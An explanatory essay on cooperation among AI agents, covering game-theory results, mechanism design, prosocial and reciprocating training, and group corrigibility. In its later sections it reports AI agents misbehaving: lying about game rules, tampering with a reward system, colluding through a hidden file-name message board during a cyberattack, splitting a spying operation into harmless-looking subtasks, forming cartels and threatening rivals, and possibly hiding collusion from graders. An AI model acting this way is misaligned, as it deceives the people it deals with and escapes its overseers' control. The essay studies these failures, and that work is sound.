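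Tirapongprasert and colleagues measured what each type of agent earned against the others, then applied the replicator equation to 2,000 resampled sets of these results. Without messages, a population of deceivers was stable in 26% of the samples. When agents could exchange messages, selection drove the deceivers out, and a benevolent population was stable in 70% of the samples. Honest agents used messages to explain accidental defections and make peace. Deceivers broke 84% of their promises to cooperate, and their partners stopped cooperating with them. But even the benevolent agents chose to cooperate only about a third of the time.

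Messages had the opposite effect in a game with four players, who each chose between harvesting apples and cleaning up pollution that would otherwise ruin the harvest. A single deceiver earned more than the other three players even without messages, and messages widened the gap:

| Average payoff per round | Deceiver | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| **With three benevolent agents, no messages** | 3.76 | 2.14 |
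| **With three benevolent agents, messages** | 7.13 | 1.38 |
| **With three neutral agents, no messages** | 3.92 | 2.03 |
| **With three neutral agents, messages** | 7.87 | 1.21 |

The deceiver had promised to clean in 43% of the rounds when it harvested. The other agents cleaned more often when they could talk, and they had no way to keep the deceiver away from the apples.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues did not simulate selection in this game, but users who compared earnings would want to copy the deceiver, and they would have reason to keep copying it as it became common. In groups of three deceivers and one benevolent agent that could send messages, each deceiver earned less than half as much as the first one had, but still earned 3.32 compared with the benevolent agent's 0.79.

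## Whether good rules suffice without cooperative agents

The deceiver in the apple game earned so much because the other players had no way under the rules to exclude it from the harvest. A designer could change those rules or try to train agents that keep their promises. Researchers disagree about which deserves more effort, much as Critch and Christiano disagreed about whether to focus on fixing the process or the AI systems in it.

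The main argument for rules is that a designer usually cannot choose who takes part. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, prompts and fine-tuning that make models more considerate can help when model providers and users choose to deploy them. But a provider that doesn't use them gets an agent that can exploit everyone else's. Good rules depend less on goodwill. Ng and Shen told their traders they had no obligation to cooperate, and the market with a mediator still survived saboteurs.

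The weakness of rules is that they can reward and punish only what somebody can check.

### An action the contract omits

Suppose the agents of two delivery firms can exchange traffic forecasts. A careful forecast costs 2 to prepare and is worth 5 to the other firm, while a careless one costs 1 and is worth 2. Without a contract, neither agent sends anything and both get 0. The firms therefore agree that an agent that sends nothing must pay the other 3. A court can check whether a forecast arrived, but not how much work went into it.

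Both agents now send forecasts, because sending a careless one costs less than the penalty. The table lists your payoff first.

| | Other is careful | Other is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **You are careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **You are careless** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The contract has raised each firm's payoff from 0 to 1 but leaves another prisoner's dilemma. Careless work earns an agent 1 more whatever the other agent does. Raising the penalty for sending nothing would not help, because a careless agent never pays it.

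*Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) calls this shortfall the cooperation gap. It is the average difference between the highest possible total payoff and the total in the best equilibrium under the rules. Here the gap is 6 − 2 = 4.

Their main theorem states that the gap is above zero for every mechanism under which, with positive probability, a situation arises where none of the best outcomes is an equilibrium. Selfish agents fall short of the best total in that situation and can't exceed the best total in any other, so they fall short on average.

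The theorem therefore adds little to its own assumption, but a supporting result explains why the assumption might hold. Suppose an agent can abandon the best outcome without changing any verifiable evidence. The mechanism then has to pay or fine the agent the same amount whether or not it defects, so the agent gains as much by defecting as it would have without the mechanism. Another supporting result covers cases where the evidence is good but the gain from defecting is greater than the largest available penalty.

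A contract can also fail to account for changing circumstances. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues used the lake from GovSim, but the remaining fish multiplied by either 1.5 or 2.5 each month instead of always doubling. From a full lake, each of the five agents can take 12 tons in a good month and still let the lake refill, but only 6.7 tons in a bad one. A contract with a single fixed limit will therefore be wrong in at least some months.

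### What concern for others can add

Huang and colleagues propose prosocial agents, which care about other agents' payoffs as well as their own. In their model, an agent maximises

own payoff + λ × total payoff

where λ measures how much it cares about the group. Preparing a careful forecast lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the total by 2, so the agent does careful work if λ is above 1/2. This is the same as valuing each of the other firm's points at more than a third of one of its own.

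A high enough λ provably makes the best outcome an equilibrium, provided the agents have enough information to identify it. At the lake, for example, a considerate agent that cannot predict the growth rate may still catch too much.

The theorem is also narrower than the paper's title suggests, because it covers only rules that respond to verifiable evidence. A firm may notice that a forecast was bad even if it can't prove this to a court. If both agents respond to a careless forecast by doing careless work for ever, careful work is worthwhile whenever the continuation probability is at least 1/3. A mediator that prepared both forecasts itself would also remove the problem. Huang and colleagues acknowledge a 1999 objection from the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, who argued that parties can sometimes write a contract in terms of payoffs when they can't describe the events behind them.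 This requires, among other things, that the parties can commit not to renegotiate.

Prosocial agents can close the gap the contract leaves, but careless agents still earn 1 more than prosocial ones, as defectors do in the one-shot game with the caps. If users copy the highest earners, prosocial agents disappear unless something protects them.

### Agents told to be selfish or prosocial

Huang and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o, in one-shot games where each agent chose whether to cooperate and how much effort to put in. Contracts could refer only to whether an agent cooperated. Some agents were told to maximise their own payoff, some were told to maximise the group's total, and others were given neither instruction. The table shows how often pairs reached the best outcome in the prisoner's dilemma.

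| Contract | Maximise own payoff | Neither instruction | Maximise group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 9% | 99.5% |
| Agreed but not enforced | 10% | 89% | 100% |
| Enforced by a program | 39% | 87% | 99.9% |

With enforced contracts, the selfish agents cooperated 82% of the time but often made little effort. When Huang and colleagues removed the choice of effort, the difference between selfish and prosocial agents shrank from 60 percentage points to 16, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

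The results for prosocial agents show little beyond the models' ability to follow instructions, since the prompt included the payoffs and told them to maximise the total. The middle column is more informative because its agents were given neither instruction. They usually kept an agreement that nobody enforced, and enforcement did not improve on this. Huang and colleagues conclude that four of the five models would not close the gap without explicit intervention, but they estimated the models' λ from games without contracts. An agreement seems to bring out cooperation that does not appear in those games.

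The percentages also exaggerate the loss that is unavoidable under a contract, because they count only the exact best outcome as a success. With the payoffs from the caps, the formula behind these games gives a pair 3.67 in total if both cooperate with high effort, 3.58 if one slacks and 3 if both do. Once a contract rules out defection, exactly one agent slacking is an equilibrium, and it loses only 2%. But the selfish agents under enforced contracts earned 37% less than prosocial agents without contracts. Much of that loss probably came from poor contracts and poor play, which better rules might prevent.

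Poor contracts were a problem at the lake. Replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones increased the group's total catch by about 120 tons. The maximum catch was 600 tons when the fish doubled every month. Enforced contracts did not increase the catch compared with having no contract. The agents often set limits far below what the lake could sustain, and when a contract was clearly inefficient, they renegotiated it in only 12% of rounds. When the fish doubled every month, the agents could have written an ideal contract, so missing evidence did not cause the failure in that case.

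Huang and colleagues also warn that a single selfish agent could make the lake collapse. They suggest that agents check one another's source code for prosocial instructions before cooperating. This check is useful only if agents run the same code they show.

### Training agents to reciprocate

An owner can easily delete a prosocial prompt, so some researchers try to build a prosocial disposition into the model itself. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, for example, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) fine-tuned models toward moral decisions. But if a model learns to cooperate unconditionally, selfish partners can still exploit it.

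Piche and colleagues measured how much agents can lose by not cooperating in a game called Trust-and-Split. Two agents divide ten coins in each round. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and the agent with the winning hand values a coin at 10 points, while the other values it at 1. They exchange messages and then state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests. Two agents that always ask for all ten coins average 27.5 points each per round, compared with 50 if they tell the truth about their hands and give every coin to the agent that values it more.

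Agents trained on their own scores learned to reveal their hands honestly and then ask for all the coins. Agents trained on the pair's combined score learned to cooperate, but greedy partners exploited them. A third method, Advantage Alignment, produced agents that reciprocate.

| Type of agent | Earns with its own type | Earns with a greedy agent | Greedy agent earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
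| Cooperative | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Reciprocating | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Advantage Alignment changes how training scores an action. The advantage of an action is how much better it turned out than average. Ordinary training considers only the agent's own advantage, but this method scores an action by

own advantage + β × partner's advantage × sum of own recent advantages

where β sets the strength of the added term, and recent rounds count for more than older ones. Suppose giving up some coins has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for its partner, and β is 0.5. If the agent's recent advantages add up to 2, the score is −1 + 0.5 × 3 × 2 = 2, so training makes the agent more generous. If they add up to −2, the score is −4, and training makes it less generous. The agent therefore learns to help partners when things have gone well for it and to stop when they have gone badly.

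If users copied the highest earners, greedy agents would displace cooperative ones from any mixed population, because greedy agents earn more against both types. Reciprocating agents would do better than greedy ones once they made up about 10% of the population. A disposition to cooperate can survive selfish partners if it is conditional on how they behave. This also depends on the rules, because an agent playing a single round with a stranger would have no past behavior to respond to.

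Piche and colleagues then trained new agents to exploit fixed opponents. One opponent was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, set to reason only briefly. The agent trained against it learned to lie about the rules, claiming that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B believed it. The agent trained against the reciprocating agent learned to cooperate.

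Two of the eight training runs with Advantage Alignment still produced greedy agents, and all three attempts to apply it to a different model in Trust-and-Split failed. The method also needs the partner's rewards during training, which a rival company may not want to share. All the games had two players, so an agent could punish its partner without hurting anyone else.

Ordinary training is risky partly because it treats other agents as a fixed part of the environment. *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026) argues that even an extremely capable system trained this way would probably not cooperate well, because deploying it changes the environment it learned to handle.

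### Feedback about the whole group

Training could also give a model more information about how its behaviour affects the group. Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, had language models write a program that controlled ten agents, then rewrite it three times after seeing the results. In one version of the experiment, the model saw only the average reward. In another, it also saw how efficient, equal, sustainable and peaceful the group had been, though it was still told to maximise the average reward.

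The extra information helped most in Cleanup, where agents collect apples that grow only if some of them give up reward to clean a river. It raised the group's reward by 54% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 20% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gallego's explanation is that a low reward can mean either too little cleaning or too much. The other measures distinguish the two, because too little cleaning makes the harvest less sustainable, while too much leaves the cleaners much poorer than the others. In a simpler game without this ambiguity, the extra information made almost no difference.

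Each result averages only three runs, and the ranges for the two kinds of feedback overlap. More importantly, all ten agents ran the same program, so none had a selfish partner. The experiment shows how feedback can help a designer who controls every agent, but it doesn't test whether the resulting behaviour would survive competition.

Gallego also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to attack the scoring system. The model found five ways to tamper with the simulation, some of which raised the reward by up to 59 times while improving the social measures. Gallego saw no such tampering when models had ordinary instructions. Still, good scores for equality and peace are weak evidence of good behaviour if the agents can influence how those scores are produced.

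### Safe agents in an unsafe group

Even if every developer trained safe agents, the agents might not be safe together. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that agents that are individually corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct them or shut them down, can lose this property as a group.

In their model, an agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. Suppose it thinks an action is equally likely to be worth 4 or −6. Acting is worth −1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person approves the action only when it is good, waiting is worth 2 on average. Uncertainty therefore gives the agent a reason to wait, as long as the person rarely makes mistakes.

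Agrawal and colleagues then imagine two countries whose AI systems detect a threat to undersea cables. A system that switches off always earns 0. The other payoffs are as follows, with the system's own listed first.

| | Other acts | Other waits | Other switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **You act** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **You wait** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |

If the other system is off, waiting for approval earns 5 and acting without it earns 4, so each system would choose to wait. If both are on, both waiting is an equilibrium, but so is both acting, because a system that expects the other to act gets 3 by acting and only 2 by waiting. If the other system is certain to stay on, acting is better when that system is more than two-thirds likely to act. A penalty of more than 1 for acting without approval would make waiting better in every case, but someone would have to be able to impose it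 on both countries.

Agents can stop waiting for a person's approval even when they aren't rivals. Agrawal and colleagues also studied agents that all receive the same payoff. If the effects of their actions add up, agents that would wait individually also wait together, however many there are. But a small interaction between the actions can change this. In one example, an agent on its own waits if it expects its action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5, and it expects 0.4. If another agent is already acting and the combination adds a bonus of 0.15, the expected value rises to 0.55. The agent is then confident enough to act without asking a person who might wrongly refuse.

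These mathematical examples do not show how often real agents would behave this way. An experiment by Anthropic found a similar problem with groups' judgment. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they shared favoured the worse option, but individual agents also had facts that should have settled the choice for the better one. A single agent with all the information almost always chose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so about 85% of the time, and groups running on other models only 17% to 36%. The agents wanted the same thing, so a fine for defecting would not have helped them.

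Attackers can use a group of agents to do harm that is hard to detect in any one agent's work. Anderson describes a hacking group that had Claude divide a spying operation into harmless-looking tasks and give them to other Claude agents. A safeguard that examined one agent at a time could miss the operation's purpose.

Agents can also influence one another. The OpenAI agents that coordinated without permission in 2026 used file names as a hidden message board, and in their reasoning they cited their peers' actions to justify continuing a real cyberattack. Anderson cautions that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much the others worsened their behavior. OpenAI had also deliberately turned off its monitoring for these tests.

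### Conflict, exploitation and collusion

Anderson, who works for the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that training against one of these failures can encourage another. OpenAI believes its agents deferred to one another partly because it had trained them to take direction from other agents. Such training makes a team more useful, but it may also make its members more willing to abandon their own tasks and collude. A developer could instead reward each agent for its own contribution, but agents might then exaggerate their work or hide it to keep others from taking the credit.

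Training agents to resist adversaries also has risks. Anderson reports that after Anthropic introduced such training, Claude lied to others, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which AI agents run competing vending-machine businesses. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to this training and to other training specific to business, and it disappeared when Anthropic removed such training from Opus 4.8. Because Anthropic named two causes, the case does not show how much of the behaviour came from learning to resist adversaries.

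Advantage Alignment is also meant to make agents hard to exploit, but it trains them to help partners when they themselves are doing well. This may be a safer way to protect agents from exploitation, though Piche and colleagues did not test it in a market where two agents could help each other at their customers' expense.

Anderson does not think having another model grade the agents' behaviour would solve the problem, because agents may learn to hide lying or collusion from the grader, and even help each other hide it, as long as it earns a higher reward. The developer would have to change the task so that honest agents earn more.
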